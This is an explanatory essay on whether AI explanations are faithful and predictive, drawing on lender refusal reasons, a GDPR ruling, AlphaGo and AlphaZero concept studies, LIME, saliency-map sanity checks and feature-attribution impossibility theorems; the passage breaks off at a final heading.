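# Does an AI's explanation tell us how it will behave?

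## What an explanation is, and what people expect from it

In AI research, an explanation is a statement, picture or list of factors offered as the reason a system produced a given output. Lenders have written such statements for decades. US credit law requires lenders who reject an applicant to give specific reasons, in practice no more than four, and an official sample form supplies wording such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

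### One refusal, four questions

Take the reason about income. A woman applies for a loan, a computer model scores her application, and the lender refuses her and writes that her income is too low. She now has an explanation. What it is worth to her depends on four separate questions:

- Is the explanation faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what produced the refusal?
- Does she understand it as the lender meant it?
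- Can she use it to predict what the system will decide in other cases, including her own next application?
- Is the behaviour it describes acceptable?

The answers to these four questions can easily differ. It's easy to treat them as one question because a careful human loan officer might earn a yes to all four.

Faithfulness is already harder than it looks, because a model can weigh a great many features and the lender reports only a few. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows that the reasons reported depend heavily on how the lender chooses them. One common method looks for the smallest change that would have led to approval. This requires a scale for comparing dollars with years, which usually comes from whatever data the lender has. Suppose the woman would have got her loan with either $8,000 more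 income or one more year in her job. If a year of employment counts as $5,000 on the lender's scale, the extra year is the smaller change, and the lender will cite her employment record. If it counts as $10,000, the lender will cite her income instead. Both reasons are true but incomplete, and what they omit can be important. Barocas and colleagues warn that an explanation built around what is easiest to change may conceal that a decision depended largely on race.

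Even when the reason is entirely faithful, the applicant can misread it. The official interpretation of the US rules lets a lender write "length of employment" without adding whether the period was too short or too long, and most people will assume too short. An applicant who reads "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" might look for a better salary when a smaller loan would have been enough. Readers of machine-written explanations disagree in much the same way. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that was asked whether a monkey would outlive a human. It answered no, explaining that monkeys live about 20 years on average and humans about 80. Some annotators thought they could infer from this how the model would answer a question about turtles and sharks, since it had shown that it compares lifespans, while others thought they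 couldn't, since it had given no lifespan for either animal.

Even an applicant who reads a faithful explanation correctly may predict badly from it. Suppose the woman moves to a better-paid job, applies again and is refused again. The model also counts length of employment, which she reset to zero by changing jobs. If she had waited for a raise from her old employer, her income and length of employment would both have increased, and a smaller raise than the lender's explanation implied might have been enough. The lender's explanation of the first refusal was true, but she also needed to know that changing jobs could count against her. Lenders also retrain their models from time to time, so a forecast that was sound when she made it may be wrong by the time she reapplies.

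Even perfect prediction would not settle whether the lender ought to behave this way. If a lender accurately told applicants that their race had counted against them, the explanation would be faithful, clear, and an excellent guide to future decisions, but the practice would still be illegal.

An explanation can also help people predict a model's decisions without describing how the model makes them. If the lender says its model uses income but the model actually uses postcodes, the applicant will still predict most decisions correctly where rich people live in rich districts. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives a starker hypothetical example of a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the silly-looking highlights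 would put them off the wrong answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system reached any of its answers.

### Terms for the rest

A post-hoc explanation is one that the system itself or a separate tool produces after the decision. Many such tools use feature attribution, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. A self-explanation is a language model's explanation, in words, of its own output. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Sun (2026) recounts in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced chains of thought mainly to get better answers to multi-step problems, not to explain anything. The model generates its answer with the reasoning text as part of its input, so the reasoning may contribute to the answer. But even a fluent chain of thought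 can rationalise an answer that the model reached in some other way.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind an output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful account of why. They also argue that nobody can check faithfulness by reading an explanation and finding it sensible, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

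Researchers cannot observe a model's "true reasoning" directly and compare an explanation with it, so they use indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Sun regards measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results for the same model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation short enough to read is an approximation and will fail somewhere, so it makes more sense to ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs, than to demand a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues note that a printout of all the numbers inside a model would be perfectly faithful but would hardly help a human reader.

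A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, which lets one ask whether the output would change too. It can serve as an explanation in its own right. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling a refused applicant that her income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 she would have received the loan. Their definition asks for a change as small as possible, with every other variable held constant. (Holding everything else constant is exactly what the woman with the new job failed to do.)

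Counterfactuals can also be used to test an explanation. Counterfactual simulatability is how well a predictor, a person or model that has read the explanation, can predict the system's output on counterfactuals. If a language model answers that eagles can fly "because all birds can fly", a predictor will infer that it would also say penguins can fly, and can then check. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, explaining that people in a Muslim-majority country do not commonly eat pork. Asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but anyone who relied on it to predict the second answer would have been wrong.

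Explanations are tested on a changed question because they often reveal the answer to the original one, so predicting the original output proves little. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, go further and treat prediction as the test of faithfulness, with a formula that measures how much an explanation improves a predictor's accuracy. This is a reasonable way to make a hidden property measurable, but the postcode lender shows that improving predictions is not the same as being faithful. An explanation can improve predictions by naming something that is only correlated with the real cause.

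### How a network comes by its rule

This matters more because AI systems don't make decisions roughly as people do. A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nobody writes its decision rule, which is whatever the weights compute after training. Training starts with weights that are more or less random. The training program feeds in a past loan application, the network produces a score, and the program measures how far that score is from what actually happened, repayment or default. The program then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this over many applications until the errors are small.

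The training error depends only on a rule's outputs, so two rules that give the same outputs on the training examples do equally well, even if one is a loan officer's rule of thumb and the other is one no loan officer would think of. Barocas and colleagues imagine a credit model that raises the scores of people with two to four years in their job and lowers the scores of people with five or more, and another in which debt hurts an applicant up to a certain income and helps above it. An engineer can rule out some of these oddities, for example by requiring that the score never fall as income rises, but someone has to decide to add that constraint. The learned rule may also turn out to be close to a human one, but training doesn't require it.

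Language models are trained to imitate human writing, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, includes the explanations people give for human decisions. A model can therefore become very good at producing the sort of reason a person would give, even if that reason played no part in producing the model's own output.

### Two meanings of "expect"

When people complain that an AI system did something unexpected, they may mean that they had predicted something else or that it ought to have done something else. An applicant who knows a lender's record can be quite sure of a refusal and still think it outrageous, while another can be astonished to get a loan and have no objection. The question about other cases concerns what people predict the system will do, and the question about acceptability concerns what they think it ought to do. A full explanation of an act does not by itself justify it.

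People confuse the two meanings, mostly because explanations are short and readers fill the gaps. Someone who reads "length of employment" will rely on her own idea of sensible lending, in which a steady job is a good thing. Her prediction then depends partly on how she thinks a lender should behave, and it will be wrong if the model marks applicants down for long service. Jacovi and Goldberg see a related mistake in research, where evaluators compare a system's explanation with the correct answer or with the reasons a person would have given. A faithful explanation of a wrong decision has to include whatever went wrong, so an evaluator looking for good reasons will score it lower.

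### Why people ask for explanations, and what European law requires

Developers want explanations that help them find faults, so faithfulness matters more to them than polish. Users want to know when to trust a system's output. Wachter and colleagues say explanations should help people affected by a decision understand it, contest it, and learn what would change the result next time. These aims can conflict. A loan applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know about the factor she cannot change, while one who just wants a loan next year needs to know about a factor she can change. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) includes persuasion among the uses of human explanations, and argues that making AI explanations more convincing for its own sake is an ethical problem.

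Courts have had to decide which of these purposes the law protects. Wachter and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does contain one. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

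The Vienna court that referred the case to the Court of Justice saw clear indications that the company had given CK incorrect information. The information showed that she had very good credit, while the actual profiling had led to the finding that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice did not treat this as established, but it held that if the two results differed, the company would have to explain why.

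Under the ruling, a person subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in reaching the result. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful. It must also be understandable, which the Court took to mean concise, intelligible and easy to access, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. If the company believes that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The right is mainly meant to let people give their own view and contest the decision, so the explanation comes before the argument about whether the decision was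 acceptable and does not replace it.

The Court added that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues had proposed, although the Court did not require it. Such an explanation would give CK a concrete basis for challenging the result. It would also have the weakness that Barocas and colleagues identified, since a company could truthfully tell her that a different address would have changed her score without telling her about another factor that had mattered more.

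## AlphaZero's chess: sound moves that grandmasters did not expect

An AI system can surprise people simply by being better at something than they are. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took an unusually long time to reply, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

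Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, regards move 37 as decisive. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. He may be overstating the move's importance, because one professional who analysed the game thought that the lead had changed several times before the endgame. But the move was certainly unusual, and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo had learned first from games between human experts and then from games against itself.

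AlphaGo played move 37 because it calculated that this gave it the best chance of winning. It chooses moves to maximise that chance, regardless of the margin, so it would take a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. This explanation is faithful and easy to understand, but it is equally true of every other move AlphaGo made. To predict move 37 from it, a commentator would have had to estimate the probabilities as well as AlphaGo did.

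### Finding a concept inside a network

A more useful explanation would identify the idea behind a move, so that people could recognise other positions where that idea applies. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without copying human games.

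AlphaZero chooses a move in two stages. A neural network takes in the position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A search procedure then uses this output to explore how the game might continue. The search produces a preferred line, which is a sequence of AlphaZero's moves and the opponent's predicted replies, along with many lines that it rated lower.

While the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384 of them. The researchers represent a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Geometrically, the list of weights is a direction in the space of possible activations.

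To find a concept, they compare the line that AlphaZero preferred with one that it rated lower. They look for a direction that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the inferior one. A direction that passes this test picks out something that the better plan has more of, perhaps active pieces. Some plans work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. Many directions could satisfy the conditions, so they search for a sparse one, in which most of the weights are zero. The thought is that a concept should contain nothing irrelevant.

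This procedure can only find concepts that correspond to straight directions, and it looks for a single concept behind each plan, though a plan may well combine several. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

It also produces many directions that are useless or already familiar. To improve their chances of finding useful new ones, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were only 75 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates the strength of chess players, so the difference between them was probably something AlphaZero had learned late in its training. The researchers then applied two filters.

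The first stage tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. The student was a copy of AlphaZero saved partway through training, which chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check that it learned something from the concept positions that it would not learn from ordinary practice. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

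The other filter tested whether a concept was new to people. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found a set of basic directions for each collection. In the 16,384-number layer, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games spanned 7,857. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's basic directions consistently reconstructed it more accurately than the human ones did. This removed a further 27.1%.

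The novelty filter shows only that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents both. It doesn't show that the pattern is new to grandmasters, who might understand it perfectly well but rarely get a position in which to use it. The researchers needed evidence from human players to determine what people can learn.

### Teaching the champions

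Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to find the best continuation in each puzzle. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Nobody named the concepts for the grandmasters or described them in words, so the grandmasters had to work out the general idea for themselves. The explanation they received was part of AlphaZero's actual search. This avoids one problem with post-hoc explanations, because nobody had to invent a plausible story about why AlphaZero preferred a move.

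| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

An answer counted as correct if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. With either score, all four players improved. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

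One puzzle shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. White has a bishop to bring into play, and the grandmaster moved it to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward (9.Bg5), to a square where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn one step. Black advances the pawn, and the bishop retreats to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This looks like a waste of time, because each side has spent an extra turn and the only difference on the board is that one of Black's pawns has moved up a square.

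In the line that AlphaZero calculated, Black moves the king to the side of the board where that pawn has advanced. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. According to Schut and colleagues, White still has the better position because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

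Once someone points this out, even a person who barely plays can follow the explanation. Human players already know that it can be worth provoking a weakness. The hard part is seeing, before making a modest bishop move, that this particular weakness will justify giving up the queen several moves later. The anonymous grandmaster who studied this concept scored 0 out of 4 on it at first and 2 out of 4 after seeing AlphaZero's lines. The same grandmaster found another of AlphaZero's ideas "useful" but "not natural".

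Even here, the researchers wrote the description of the concept, and they warn that it may not capture everything. Another of their examples is harder to describe. Most players would keep attacking Black's king, but AlphaZero pulls its queen back and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues say the concept is difficult to name without oversimplifying, and their rough label, manoeuvring that spans the whole board, would give a student little idea of when to use it.

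### How much did they learn?

The study offers evidence that people can learn from a machine's ideas. The players were already among the best in the world at chess, yet a few worked examples changed what they played. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Seeing some of AlphaZero's moves helped them with others, which suggests that the moves are not simply inscrutable.

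It is hard to say how much it helped. There were only four players, and each player's score on a concept was based on four puzzles before and about four different ones after. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but with so few, a player could easily get an easier set the second time. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. That standard error seems too small. Eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3 by the ordinary calculation. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but the result is much less secure than the published figure suggests.

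The more serious problem is that the study had no control group. Four other champions who spent the same time on AlphaZero's lines from random positions might also have improved, just by learning to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility, although they think players of this calibre already look for surprising ideas routinely. Their own experiment with the student program gives some reason to worry, because training on the positions for one concept also improved the student's play in random positions, and by more than training on random positions did. If the same was true of the grandmasters, part of their gain was general learning that had little to do with the particular concepts.

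Even with explanations, experts could not reliably anticipate AlphaZero's moves. After studying its calculations, four of the world's strongest players still missed its choice in 27 of 51 puzzles. An ordinary player would presumably do worse. The explanations were not false, and the players understood chess, but they had seen only a few examples of an idea and had to judge whether a new position called for it.

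Some of the misses were probably near misses. The 2023 version describes players who mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose something else, so they evidently saw the move but underrated it. Schut and colleagues suspect that humans have firmer expectations about which ideas are relevant in a position, while AlphaZero puts less weight on the nominal value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. More time might have helped the grandmasters, and so might the chance to try their preferred moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. They couldn't do this in the study, but the researchers suggest allowing it in future, since it would show players why their own choices fell short.

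A right answer also does not prove that a grandmaster had grasped AlphaZero's reason. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model. The puzzles test only the outputs, so a player who found the bishop move for reasons unrelated to the direction the researchers extracted would get the same score.

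### Could some concepts be beyond us?

The champions' mistakes leave open the possibility that AlphaZero uses some ideas no human could learn. Schut and colleagues picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping sets, H and M. The overlap is substantial. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The grandmaster study concerns M − H, the knowledge found only in the machine.

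That remainder could include ideas that people haven't learned yet, like the bishop move before 2023, and perhaps ideas that people can't learn. The study could find only the first kind, because its teachability filter removed any concept that the researchers failed to teach to an earlier version of AlphaZero. The discarded 97.6% may be mostly noise, but success with concepts selected for being teachable can't show that everything AlphaZero relies on is teachable.

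Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms of neural networks that generalise, meaning networks that have learned to handle new cases and haven't just memorised old ones. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Alien concepts, which a machine uses but humans cannot understand, would be counterexamples. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its internal workings, cannot succeed unless the principle is true. This explains why researchers in the field would want to believe the principle, but it isn't evidence for it.

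*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues for taking the pessimistic possibility seriously in large language models. It defines a xeno-representation as an internal distinction that a model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. Claiming that a model has such representations is much stronger than claiming that it is very capable or has surprising ideas. It also differs from what the OpenAI researcher Jakub Pachocki means when he describes advanced AI as an "alien mind". Move 37 would not qualify, because Go players could appreciate it once they had seen it, even though hardly anyone would have thought of it.

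Part of their case is a counting argument that a network's internal states have more possible properties than there are human descriptions. It relies on standard results about infinite sets and goes roughly as follows. Any description is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle put all the descriptions in a numbered list, starting with the shortest. Property 1 is the property given by the first description that describes one, property 2 by the next, and so on. Now imagine an idealised network with infinitely many internal states, and suppose some of them are numbered too. A property divides the states into those that have it and those that lack it. We can therefore define a new property that state 1 has exactly when it lacks property 1, state 2 has exactly when it lacks property 2, and so on forever. The new property differs from every numbered property on at least one state,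 so no description on the list describes it.

The mathematics is correct, but it shows only that indescribable properties are possible. It applies equally to a pendulum, whose position can in theory take infinitely many values. Pendulum positions therefore also have indescribable properties, but we don't conclude from this that pendulums use them.

Applying the counting argument to a real network raises a further difficulty. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has a finite, though astronomical, number of internal states. Any property it computes also has a finite description, which consists of the file containing its weights and a note of which activation to read and what value counts as high. The properties that the counting argument guarantees have no finite description, so a real network cannot be using them.

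So the argument addresses the wrong kind of inaccessibility. A description made of billions of weights exists, but no one can understand it. We need to know whether a shorter, more meaningful description is available, and we cannot learn that about any particular network by counting. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that whether trained models contain representations outside human concepts is an empirical question. They propose to investigate it by locating a representation, identifying when it is present, altering it and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour, without first having to say what the representation means.

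If someone carried out this programme and found a representation that strongly affected a model's answers but that nobody could interpret, it would still be hard to show that no human ever could. The lack of a name is weak evidence that a concept is alien. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can see the difference and learn the words. Schut and colleagues couldn't find satisfactory names for AlphaZero's concepts, but their grandmasters still seem to have learned something from examples.

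A system that uses an alien concept could still be predictable. If researchers could measure when the concept's representation was active and knew what usually followed, they could forecast some of the system's behaviour without understanding why it happened, just as a loan applicant might predict a lender's decisions from postcodes. Their forecasts might be good, but might also fail without warning in conditions they hadn't tested.

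### The move that AlphaGo misjudged

Lee also played a surprising move in Seoul, after AlphaGo had secured the match by winning the first three games. Move 78 of the fourth game impressed the commentators, and Google estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, never recovered, and resigned.

WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) includes the explanation Hassabis gave at the time. He wrote that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, but thought it was doing well and did not realise its error until move 87. He clarified that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant only the output of AlphaGo's value network, which estimates its chance of winning. That estimate was around 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87.

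Lee's move 78 may not have been sound. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a top-ranked professional who had commentated on the match, went through the game carefully and became convinced that the move didn't work. If he was right, AlphaGo had a good answer but couldn't see that the move failed, while a human expert with time to study the position could. Senior members of the DeepMind team were still trying to understand the mistake the next day. They knew what the value network had estimated at each move, but not why it had been so wrong.

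The 70% figure accurately reflected AlphaGo's estimate, but it was a poor guide to the game. A spectator who relied on it would not have known that anything was wrong until move 87, eight moves after the mistake. Commentators had also learned from move 37 in game two to be slow to call AlphaGo's strange moves mistakes, and that otherwise sensible caution was wrong at move 79.

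## The husky taken for a wolf: explaining an image classifier from outside

Schut and colleagues could read every activation inside AlphaZero, but someone who buys an AI system from another company can often only feed it inputs and see what comes out. In 2016 three researchers published a tool that produces explanations from inputs and outputs alone, and tried it on an image classifier they had deliberately made bad.

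In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Nothing in the training favoured looking at the animal, since snow alone was enough to label every photograph correctly. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

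### How LIME explains one photograph

An image classifier outputs a label and nothing else, so a separate tool has to supply the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues called theirs LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. ("Model-agnostic" means that it works with any classifier.)

LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies of the photograph, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and runs every copy through the classifier. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts the classifier's score from the patches that remain visible. The formula gives each patch a weight and adds up the weights of the visible ones. LIME chooses the weights that minimise

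Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z is one of the altered copies, f(z) is the classifier's score for it, g(z) is the formula's prediction of that score, and π(z) is a number that is larger for copies closer to the original. LIME also limits how many patches the formula can use, so that a person can take it in. The explanation is the photograph with only the most heavily weighted patches showing.

Suppose a photograph of a husky had only two patches, the dog and the snow, and the classifier scored it 0.90 for "wolf". The score falls to 0.88 with the dog greyed out, 0.15 with the snow greyed out, and 0.13 with both greyed out. A formula that starts at 0.13 and adds 0.02 if the dog is visible and 0.75 if the snow is visible fits all four scores exactly, so LIME would show the snow as its explanation.

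The formula describes the classifier only for images close to this photograph. It can work there even though the full rule may be far too complicated for any such formula, just as a short stretch of a winding road can look straight.

### What the students noticed

The husky experiment had 27 participants, all graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight of the answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the students the same photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions.

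Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The explanations succeeded in exposing a rule that no person would use to tell a wolf from a dog, and in lowering trust in an untrustworthy classifier. A student who understood them could also predict the classifier's mistakes, such as calling a husky on a ski slope a wolf.

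LIME also helped people with no training in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. On ordinary web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy fell to 57%. Online workers looked at the explanations and marked words for the classifier to ignore. After three rounds, each taking a worker under four minutes on average, the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages, which the workers had never seen.

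The husky experiment was small and had no control group, so some students may have thought of snow simply because they looked at the photographs a second time. The experiment also suited LIME, which can only show patches of a photograph, because snow occupies particular patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", which LIME couldn't explain because no patch is responsible for the label.

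The researchers also knew in advance that the classifier used snow, because they had built it to. Someone explaining an unfamiliar classifier doesn't have a known answer to check the explanation against. Ribeiro and colleagues did test LIME on simple text classifiers whose important words they could read off directly, and it found more than 90% of those words. But people mostly want such tools for classifiers that they can't check this way.

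### Pictures that hardly depend on the network

Many other tools produce a saliency map, a picture marking the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Most of these tools do look inside the network. The simplest calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, a quantity called the gradient. Others modify this calculation to get cleaner pictures.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to test such tools without knowing the right answer. If someone replaces a network's weights with random numbers, the network no longer recognises anything, so an explanation of how it recognises birds should change drastically. The researchers randomised a trained network one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the new maps with the original.

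The plain gradient maps changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which finds the broad regions that raise the score for a label. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, and still showed a crisp outline of the bird. An edge detector, which is standard image software that does not use the network, also produced a crisp outline.

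In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each picture, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have been showing how the scans related to the diagnoses.

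*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results of the randomisation test depend on the pictures. When a picture contains a single digit on an empty background, any map has little else to highlight. The paper therefore uses pictures containing several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. These results show that Guided Backpropagation doesn't always ignore the network. Judging a map by whether it looks sensible is still unreliable, because a network that has learned nothing can produce a sensible-looking map.

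### A negative score for something that raises the output

Feature attributions can also mislead when the tool calculates them correctly. One popular family of methods uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payout among the members of a team. Here the payout is the model's output for the case in question minus its average output over a set of reference inputs, and the method divides it among the features.

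When a model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley attribution is the model's output minus its average output over the reference inputs. For example, if the model is f(x) = x² and the reference inputs are 0 and 3, the reference outputs are 0 and 9, which average 4.5. At x = 2 the output is 4, so the attribution is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5.

Raising x from 2 to 3 raises the output from 4 to 9, even though the score at x = 2 is negative. The score correctly measures how the output compares with the average, but a reader will probably take it to mean that x is holding the output down and that a higher x would lower it further. A score of zero can also mislead, because at x ≈ 2.12 the output equals the average and the attribution is zero, although the output is climbing steeply there.

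The reader can't solve this by interpreting the score more cleverly. A second model could give the same outputs as the first at x = 0, 2 and 3, but have an output that dips as x passes through 2 before climbing to 9. Its attribution at x = 2 would also be −0.5, even though a small increase in x from there raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the reference average. Second, when a model just adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's contribution. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, another well-known method, have both properties.

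Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as some feature increases near a particular case, and has only the attribution to guess from. Any rule she uses for guessing has one worst-case success rate on rising models and another on falling models. Always guessing "rising" gives 100% and 0%, while tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%. By the theorem, the two rates can never add up to more than 100%, so in the worst case her rule is no better than a coin toss. The same limit applies to deciding whether the model responds to the feature at all.

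The theorem requires a model from a class, such as neural networks, that is flexible enough to include functions with a few bends, and some reference inputs that are not close to the case in question. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is a straight-line formula. It shows that the user has no guarantee that a model behaves as its attribution score suggests, because for every model that does, there is another with the same score that does the opposite. It doesn't show that any given attribution is misleading.

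Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets to see whether the methods did better in practice than in the worst case. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME, to which the theorem doesn't apply, and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data such as credit applications. On images, no method did noticeably better than chance, though these tests were about single pixels, which matter less to people than patches of snow.

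These errors have practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain entry requirements had no effect on the survival results. That may be true, but the scores didn't establish it.

Their remedy is to change the feature and run the model again, many times if necessary. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. This is the counterfactual test from the loan example. A lender who wants to know how a higher income would affect an application can enter the higher income and see the result.

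Correlated features cause a further problem. Suppose a lender trains two equally accurate credit models, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on postcode. A faithful ranking of the features has to put income first for one model and postcode first for the other, so it isn't stable, meaning it can change when the lender retrains. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful, stable and able to order every pair of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) has a related result for very simple functions, and suggests giving one score to a group of related features. An applicant would then learn that "income and postcode" counted against her, which is more reliable but gives her less to act on.

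### Can people predict the classifier?

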